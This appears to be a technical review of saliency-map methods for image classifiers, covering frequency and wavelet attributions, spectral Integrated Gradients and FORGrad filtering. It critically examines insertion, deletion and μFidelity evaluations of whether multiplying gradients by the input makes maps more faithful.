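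They also compared the wavelet method with pixel-based Integrated Gradients on four ImageNet classifiers. Insertion adds features to a blank input in order of importance, and deletion removes them from the image in the same order. A good ranking gives a much higher class probability under insertion than under deletion. The average difference was 0.373 for wavelets and 0.001 for pixels. But the wavelet test inserted wavelet coefficients and the pixel test inserted pixels, and a few coarse coefficients already give a blurred but recognizable picture, while a few scattered pixels don't. The wavelet method did worse on μ-Fidelity (0.171 against 0.228), which measures how well the scores of groups of features correlate with the drop in class probability when those groups are removed.

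The eight-pixel row shows that "scale" shouldn't be taken too literally, because a Haar wavelet contribution can change scale when an edge moves. At first, the edge detector's whole output of 2 goes to the coarsest scale, which compares the left half with the right half. If the row shifts one pixel to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front, the output is still 2, but all of it goes to the finest scale. The edge now lies inside one of the pairs of adjacent pixels that this scale compares. The Fourier contributions don't change.

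This conflicts with a claim by Kasmi and colleagues that the importance of a scale at a location does not depend on the wavelet. Their evidence is that insertion and deletion scores for images agreed to eight decimal places across three wavelets. Such exact agreement is puzzling, since removing a coefficient changes the image differently for each wavelet.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Another way to use coarse and fine structure is to keep scoring pixels but change the path. The path affects the scores when inputs interact. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, the straight line gives each input ½, but a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$.

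Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that adds broad structure before fine detail in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They reason that the straight-line path from baseline to image adds both at once, so the network's erratic responses to fine detail accumulate along the whole path. Their method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to decompose the difference between image and baseline into patterns, each the product of one column profile and one row profile. It adds the strongest patterns first, with some overlap. The resulting map still satisfies completeness, but it does not show how much each pattern or frequency contributed.

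The SVD patterns are ordered by strength, which Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly the same as ordering them by frequency. The strongest patterns in natural photographs tend to be coarse, but a checkerboard, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, is a single SVD pattern and would enter early if it were strong.

They compared paths using insertion minus deletion, on three collections of photographs and three networks. The table gives averages over the nine combinations.

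| Path from baseline to image | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| No path (input-times-gradient) | 0.211 |
| Cosine waves, coarse first | 0.273 |
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 0.288 |
| Wavelets, coarse first | 0.335 |
| Laplacian pyramid (a blurred image plus layers of detail) | 0.351 |
| Gradual deblurring (Blur Integrated Gradients) | 0.390 |
| SVD patterns, strongest first | 0.405 |

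SVD did best on average, though gradual deblurring beat it on two of the nine combinations. Cosine waves are the closest of these alternatives to a Fourier basis, but adding them from coarse to fine did slightly worse than the straight line. Adding low frequencies first therefore doesn't by itself explain the gain, which Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute to the way SVD adapts to each picture.

The evidence for reduced noise is weaker. The paper shows example maps with fewer scattered specks, and its Fourier plots confirm that fine detail enters late. But those plots describe the images along the path, and the paper does not measure the spectrum of the finished maps. A higher insertion score doesn't establish that a map has less high-frequency content.

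The coarse-to-fine path also cannot remove fine detail from every map. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path from a given baseline gives the same scores. For the alternating model, a coarse-to-fine path from zero would therefore reproduce the input-times-gradient map. Any reduction in noise has to come from the network's nonlinearity.

### The choice of basis

The main objection to frequency scores is that the choice of basis is a choice of question. Write the image as $x = Bz$, where the columns of $B$ are the chosen patterns and $z$ holds their strengths. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $B^\top g$, so

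$$\sum_j z_j\,(B^\top g)_j = z^\top B^\top g = x^\top g$$

Every basis gives the same total but divides it differently. For the edge detector's output of 2, the contributions are −1 and 3 from pixels, 1 and 1 from Fourier waves, or 2 from a single Haar wavelet, and all three divisions are correct.

The arithmetic does little to constrain how the score is divided among the patterns. In the extreme case, if the first pattern in the basis is the image itself and the others are perpendicular to it, the first pattern receives the entire score. This explanation is complete and perfectly concentrated but useless, since we learn only that the image produced the output.

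The axioms fix the scores only after someone has decided what the features are. The proof by Taimeskhanov and Garreau for linear models also works if the coordinates are wave strengths instead of pixels, in which case the scores must be the product of input and gradient in Fourier coordinates.

The plain gradient also depends on the basis used for the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) studies a different change, to the coordinates of the model's weights, which leaves input gradients unchanged. In the sine-wave test, using the same network and task throughout, the product scored 0.94 over whole signals and the plain gradient scored 0.51. In short windows, the product scored only 0.36 against the plain gradient's 0.51, because short windows cannot separate neighbouring frequencies.

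Kechris and colleagues accept that choosing the transform is part of the task, and they warn that a poor choice gives clean-looking maps that may mislead. Neatness is therefore a bad reason to prefer one basis, and researchers who try several and publish the tidiest map are again judging explanations by how they look. A basis that separates fine from coarse suits questions about fine detail, while pixels or wavelets suit questions about location.

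## Do multiplication and filtering make maps more faithful?

A tidy map can mislead, so maps need to be judged by something other than eye. The usual test is to change the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how the classifier's output changes. Two groups have run such tests on maps with and without multiplication by the image. One found that multiplying made the scores worse, and the other found that it mostly made them slightly better.

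### Insertion, deletion, μFidelity and stability

A good map scores high on insertion and low on deletion. Each score is the average class probability as the test adds or removes pixels in ranked order. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness.

The three-pixel image from the start of the report shows how the ranking matters. Its pixel values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and its gradient is 2, −3 and 5. Suppose deleted pixels become zero and the model is linear, so the original image's score is 0.8. The table gives the average score over the four stages, from no pixels changed to all three.

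| Ranking | Order | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed product | 1, 3, 2 | 1.225 | −0.425 | 1.65 |
| Signed gradient | 3, 1, 2 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 1.00 |
| Absolute product | 1, 2, 3 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Absolute gradient | 3, 2, 1 | 0.075 | 0.725 | −0.65 |
| Signed product, reversed | 2, 3, 1 | −0.425 | 1.225 | −1.65 |

Setting pixel $i$ to zero in a linear model lowers the score by exactly $x_i g_i$, so no deletion order lowers the score faster than ranking pixels by the signed product. This gives the product a built-in advantage in any test that deletes pixels by setting them to zero, which is the product's own baseline, at least when the network is close to linear.

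For the same reason, the signed product of a linear model would get a perfect 1 on μFidelity. μFidelity is the correlation, across random groups of pixels, between a group's total score and the drop in output when that group is deleted. Stability is the distance between the map of an image and the map of a slightly noisy copy, so lower numbers are better and "instability" is a clearer name.

### Integrated Gradients with and without the factor

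Mehrpanah and colleagues compared two versions of Integrated Gradients, one that multiplies the averaged gradient by image minus baseline, as is usual, and one that uses the averaged gradient alone. They also tested versions that square the gradient at each point of the path before averaging. They used 10,000 ImageNet images and changed single pixels.

| Map | ViT-B/16 insertion | ViT-B/16 deletion | ResNet-50 deletion |
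|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| Averaged gradient, multiplied | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| Squared gradient | 0.401 | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| Squared gradient, multiplied | 0.396 | 0.211 | 0.187 |

Multiplying by the input worsened deletion scores in every comparison, by 0.019 to 0.029, which is more than their published margins of ±0.007 to ±0.011. It made almost no difference to insertion scores on the vision transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that multiplication makes the maps look better but perform worse.

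The first two rows are weak evidence for this because of how the pixels were ordered. According to the caption of their results table, Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked the unsquared maps by the negative of the gradient, because their formula for the average gradient begins with a minus sign. But that minus sign cancels another one in the Fourier transform, so the formula already gives the gradient with the correct sign. For the score $\sin(2\pi x)$ at $x = 0$, for example, it gives the correct slope of +6.28. Negating the multiplied map puts the pixels that count most against the class at the top of the ranking, as in the last row of the three-pixel table.

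The mistake would hurt the unmultiplied map less if zero encodes a mid-grey. Some pixels then lie above the baseline and others below it, so the sign of the gradient alone indicates little about the effect of replacing a pixel. Whatever the cause, the multiplied map's insertion score minus its deletion score is −0.012 on the transformer, which is no better than a useless ranking might get.

Squaring removes the sign, so the last two rows don't have this problem. In those rows, the map without multiplication still scores higher, 0.215 to 0.185, when deletion is subtracted from insertion. But a squared map no longer satisfies completeness and can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. The large improvement from squaring is also less impressive if the unsquared maps were ranked backwards.

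### The product against the plain gradient

Muzellec and colleagues tested input-times-gradient itself, on 1,280 ImageNet images. These are their scores before any filtering:

| | ResNet50, gradient | ResNet50, product | ConvNeXt, gradient | ConvNeXt, product | ViT, gradient | ViT, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| μFidelity | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
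| Instability | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.00007 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The product scored better on faithfulness but worse on μFidelity for all three networks. It would have scored better on both if the networks were nearly linear, so the μFidelity result suggests that deleting whole groups of pixels takes a network outside the range where the gradient predicts its behaviour.

The instability scores are hard to use. Those for the plain gradient differ by a factor of almost 10,000 between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, which suggests that they depend on the size of the values in each map. If so, halving every value in a map would halve its instability without changing the map's pattern. Multiplying by the image also changes the size of the values, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.42 on ResNet50 doesn't establish that the product is more stable.

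The two studies can both be right about what they measured. One compared the product with the gradient at a single point, and the other started from a gradient already averaged along a path. They also treated signs differently. A further experiment by Muzellec and colleagues points to another reason, which is what the test puts in place of a deleted pixel. They normally used zero, but they repeated the ResNet50 test with random values between −1 and 1:

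| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Filtered gradient | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Product with filtered gradient | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

(The differences here are recalculated, since the published ones include 0.17 for the gradient and 0.35 for the last row, which don't match the other columns.)

With noise as the replacement, the product falls behind the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients suffers much more, dropping from 0.24 to 0.06. A linear model shows why the replacement matters. Setting a pixel of value $x$ to zero changes the score by $|x|\,|g|$. Replacing it with a random value between −1 and 1 changes the score by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of

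$$|g|\sqrt{x^2 + \tfrac13}$$

If two pixels have the same gradient and values of 0.9 and 0.1, the brighter one matters nine times as much when pixels are replaced with zero, but only about 1.8 times as much when they are replaced with noise. Multiplying by the image therefore exaggerates the difference when the replacement is noise. So the product's small advantage on ResNet50 is partly due to the test, and on this evidence the multiplication can shift the scores a little in either direction.

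The more recent path comparison by Kim, Lee and colleagues measures the benefit of the path. It can't show whether multiplying by the image makes maps more faithful, because all its maps include the image as a factor.

### Filtering the gradient before multiplying

Muzellec and colleagues designed FORGrad to remove the gradient's high spatial frequencies. For the product, the method works as follows:

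1. Compute the gradient and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. Set every frequency above a cut-off $\sigma$ to zero, and transform back.
3. Multiply the filtered gradient $g_\sigma$ by the image.

They choose the cut-off separately for each network and type of map. They try values from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down towards zero, and keep the one with the highest average faithfulness score on 1,280 images. They then test the method on another 1,280 images. In their example for the product, the map is noisy at a cut-off of 220, has larger and clearer patches at 80, and is too diffuse at 5. The best cut-off is 10, which keeps less than 1% of the gradient's frequency components.

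On ResNet50, the filter raised the product's faithfulness score from 0.20 to 0.26 and lowered its instability from 0.42 to 0.35, while μFidelity stayed at 0.36. Filtering increased the time to compute 100 maps only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.77 seconds. RISE, the masking method, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds.

The other networks gained less. The product's score went from 0.05 to 0.06 on ConvNeXt and stayed at 0.16 on ViT. The score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt, although Muzellec and colleagues write that filtering consistently improves gradient methods. That drop is odd because the search for a cut-off includes the option of not filtering.

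Filtering also reverses the order of the two maps on ResNet50. Before filtering, the product scored 0.20 and the plain gradient 0.18. Afterwards, the product scored 0.26 and the plain gradient 0.28. This may be because multiplication helps a rough gradient by suppressing its noise wherever the image is close to zero, and a smooth gradient has less noise to suppress. On ViT, where filtering had little effect, the product still scored higher.

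### What the filter leaves out

The frequency contributions $C(k)$ from the previous section give an exact account of what happens to the product's total:

$$\sum_i x_i\,(g_\sigma)_i = \sum_{|k| \le \sigma} C(k)$$

The scores in the filtered product add up to the part of the original total that came from the image's low frequencies. In the eight-pixel row, the one-cycle and three-cycle components each contributed 1 to the edge detector's output of 2, so removing everything above two cycles from the gradient leaves pixel scores that add up to 1. Filtering the gradient therefore breaks completeness in a ReLU network without bias terms, unless the contributions of the removed frequencies add up to zero.

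The finished map still has fine detail, but all of it depends on the image. If the gradient has no frequencies above 10 cycles, its product with the image can contain a 50-cycle wave only if the image has waves between 40 and 60 cycles. Critics say that the fine structure in a product map comes from the image, and this description fits the filtered version much better than the unfiltered one, even though the filtered version gets the higher score.

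Whether filtering makes a gradient map more faithful depends on how faithfulness is measured. In their later study of ReLU networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a smoother substitute for the model, which makes the maps less faithful. Their explanation gap compares average frequencies, so a filter that removes most of the gradient's frequencies would score badly almost by definition. Insertion and deletion measure how well the map ranks pixels for removal. A filtered gradient can describe the model's sensitivities less accurately and still rank pixels better, because removing many pixels is a large change and the exact gradient only describes very small ones.

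### The gradient's detail or the image's?

Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. If the image's fine detail were doing the harm, this should work at least as well, since it removes fine detail from both sources. These are the faithfulness scores on ResNet50:

| Method | No filter | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
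| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

For the product, filtering the gradient before multiplying gained 0.06, while filtering the finished map gained 0.02. This suggests that the harm comes from the gradient's fine detail, and that the image's fine detail is harmless or even useful by this measure. Filtering the finished map preserves completeness because it keeps the zero-frequency term, and therefore the total of the scores. Filtering the gradient does not preserve completeness, yet it produced the better map on this test.

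The SmoothGrad row makes this reading less secure. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the image, and filtering the gradients before averaging them gives the same result as filtering their average. With the same cut-off, the two versions should be identical unless another step, such as taking absolute values or merging the colour channels, comes between the filtering and the averaging. But their scores differ by 0.05, slightly more than the 0.04 difference for the product. Whatever causes the SmoothGrad difference could also explain the product's. A better comparison would keep every other step fixed and filter only the gradient, only the image, or both before multiplying them.

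### What the measures reward

To check their measures for bias, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 smooth and 1,000 rough random maps, none of which contained any information about the model. Each smooth map had a single soft blob at a random position, and the rough maps had the same values scattered over the image.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
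| Plain gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, smooth | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random, rough | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

μFidelity clearly favours roughness. A rough random map scored 0.310, not far below the real gradient's 0.390 and more than twice as high as the smooth random map. One would expect a random map to have a correlation near zero, so something besides the importance of pixels must raise the score. If the groups of deleted pixels varied in size, for example, larger groups would have both larger drops and larger sums, and scattered scores would track the size of the group better than a blob does.

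Muzellec and colleagues use this bias to explain why filtering didn't improve μFidelity. They see no bias in the faithfulness score, but the rough random maps also beat the smooth ones on that score, by 0.059, about as much as the product gained from FORGrad. The whole advantage comes from deletion, where replacing randomly scattered pixels (0.138) worked almost as well as following the gradient (0.127). On insertion, the rough maps did slightly worse than the smooth ones. Replacing isolated pixels all over a photograph adds visual noise, which can confuse a classifier wherever the pixels are.

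This bias puts FORGrad at a disadvantage, so a preference for smooth maps does not explain the filter's gain. But it casts doubt on the case against multiplication. On the transformer, multiplying the squared map worsened deletion by 0.025 and insertion by only 0.005, so most of the loss was on deletion, the measure that favours scattered pixels. If multiplying by the image concentrates the high scores in fewer regions, deletion would get worse even if the map were no less accurate.

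A cut-off chosen by the faithfulness score may suit a peculiarity of that measure. Testing on new images can't reveal this, though it does guard against a cut-off that suits only the tuning images. The best cut-off for faithfulness was often not the best for μFidelity. The statistical evidence for improvement was also weaker for deletion than for insertion. Across methods and networks, the Bayes factor, which compares the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none, was 1.79 for deletion and 11.33 for insertion. In the test with noisy replacements, the filter raised the product's insertion score from 0.23 to 0.33 but worsened its deletion score from 0.08 to 0.11. The filter seems to help mostly by picking out pixels that are recognizable when put together.

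### Single pixels and patches

The size of the piece removed also determines which frequencies affect the result. In the eight-pixel row, the first two bright pixels both have a value of 3. For the model with the alternating gradient, deleting the first lowers the score by 3, but deleting both leaves it unchanged because their contributions are 3 and −3. A test on aligned pairs would therefore miss the model's high sensitivity to each of these pixels, which a test on single pixels would detect.

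Mehrpanah and colleagues describe patch removal as a second low-pass filter, applied during the evaluation instead of the explanation. They used single pixels for their main results because their theory concerns individual pixel values. They also repeated the ResNet-50 test with patches 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide around each selected pixel, and report that the trends their theory predicted still held.

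Patches also change how much of the image a map removes. When Mehrpanah and colleagues selected the top 1% of pixels in an example plain gradient map, the three patch sizes removed 5%, 8% and 11% of the image. With the largest patches, selecting 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image would remove less than 2% of it if the pixels formed a single round blob, but up to 49% if they were all isolated. The researchers therefore scored each map by the area removed rather than the number of pixels selected. Without that correction, rough maps would appear to find important pixels faster because they remove more of the image.

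None of these tests involves a person reading a map. Mehrpanah and colleagues judged for themselves that multiplication improves visual quality, and Muzellec and colleagues likewise judged their filtered maps to be easier to interpret. A direct test would show people the same classifier's maps with and without multiplication, and with and without the filter, then ask them to predict how the classifier will respond when part of the picture changes.
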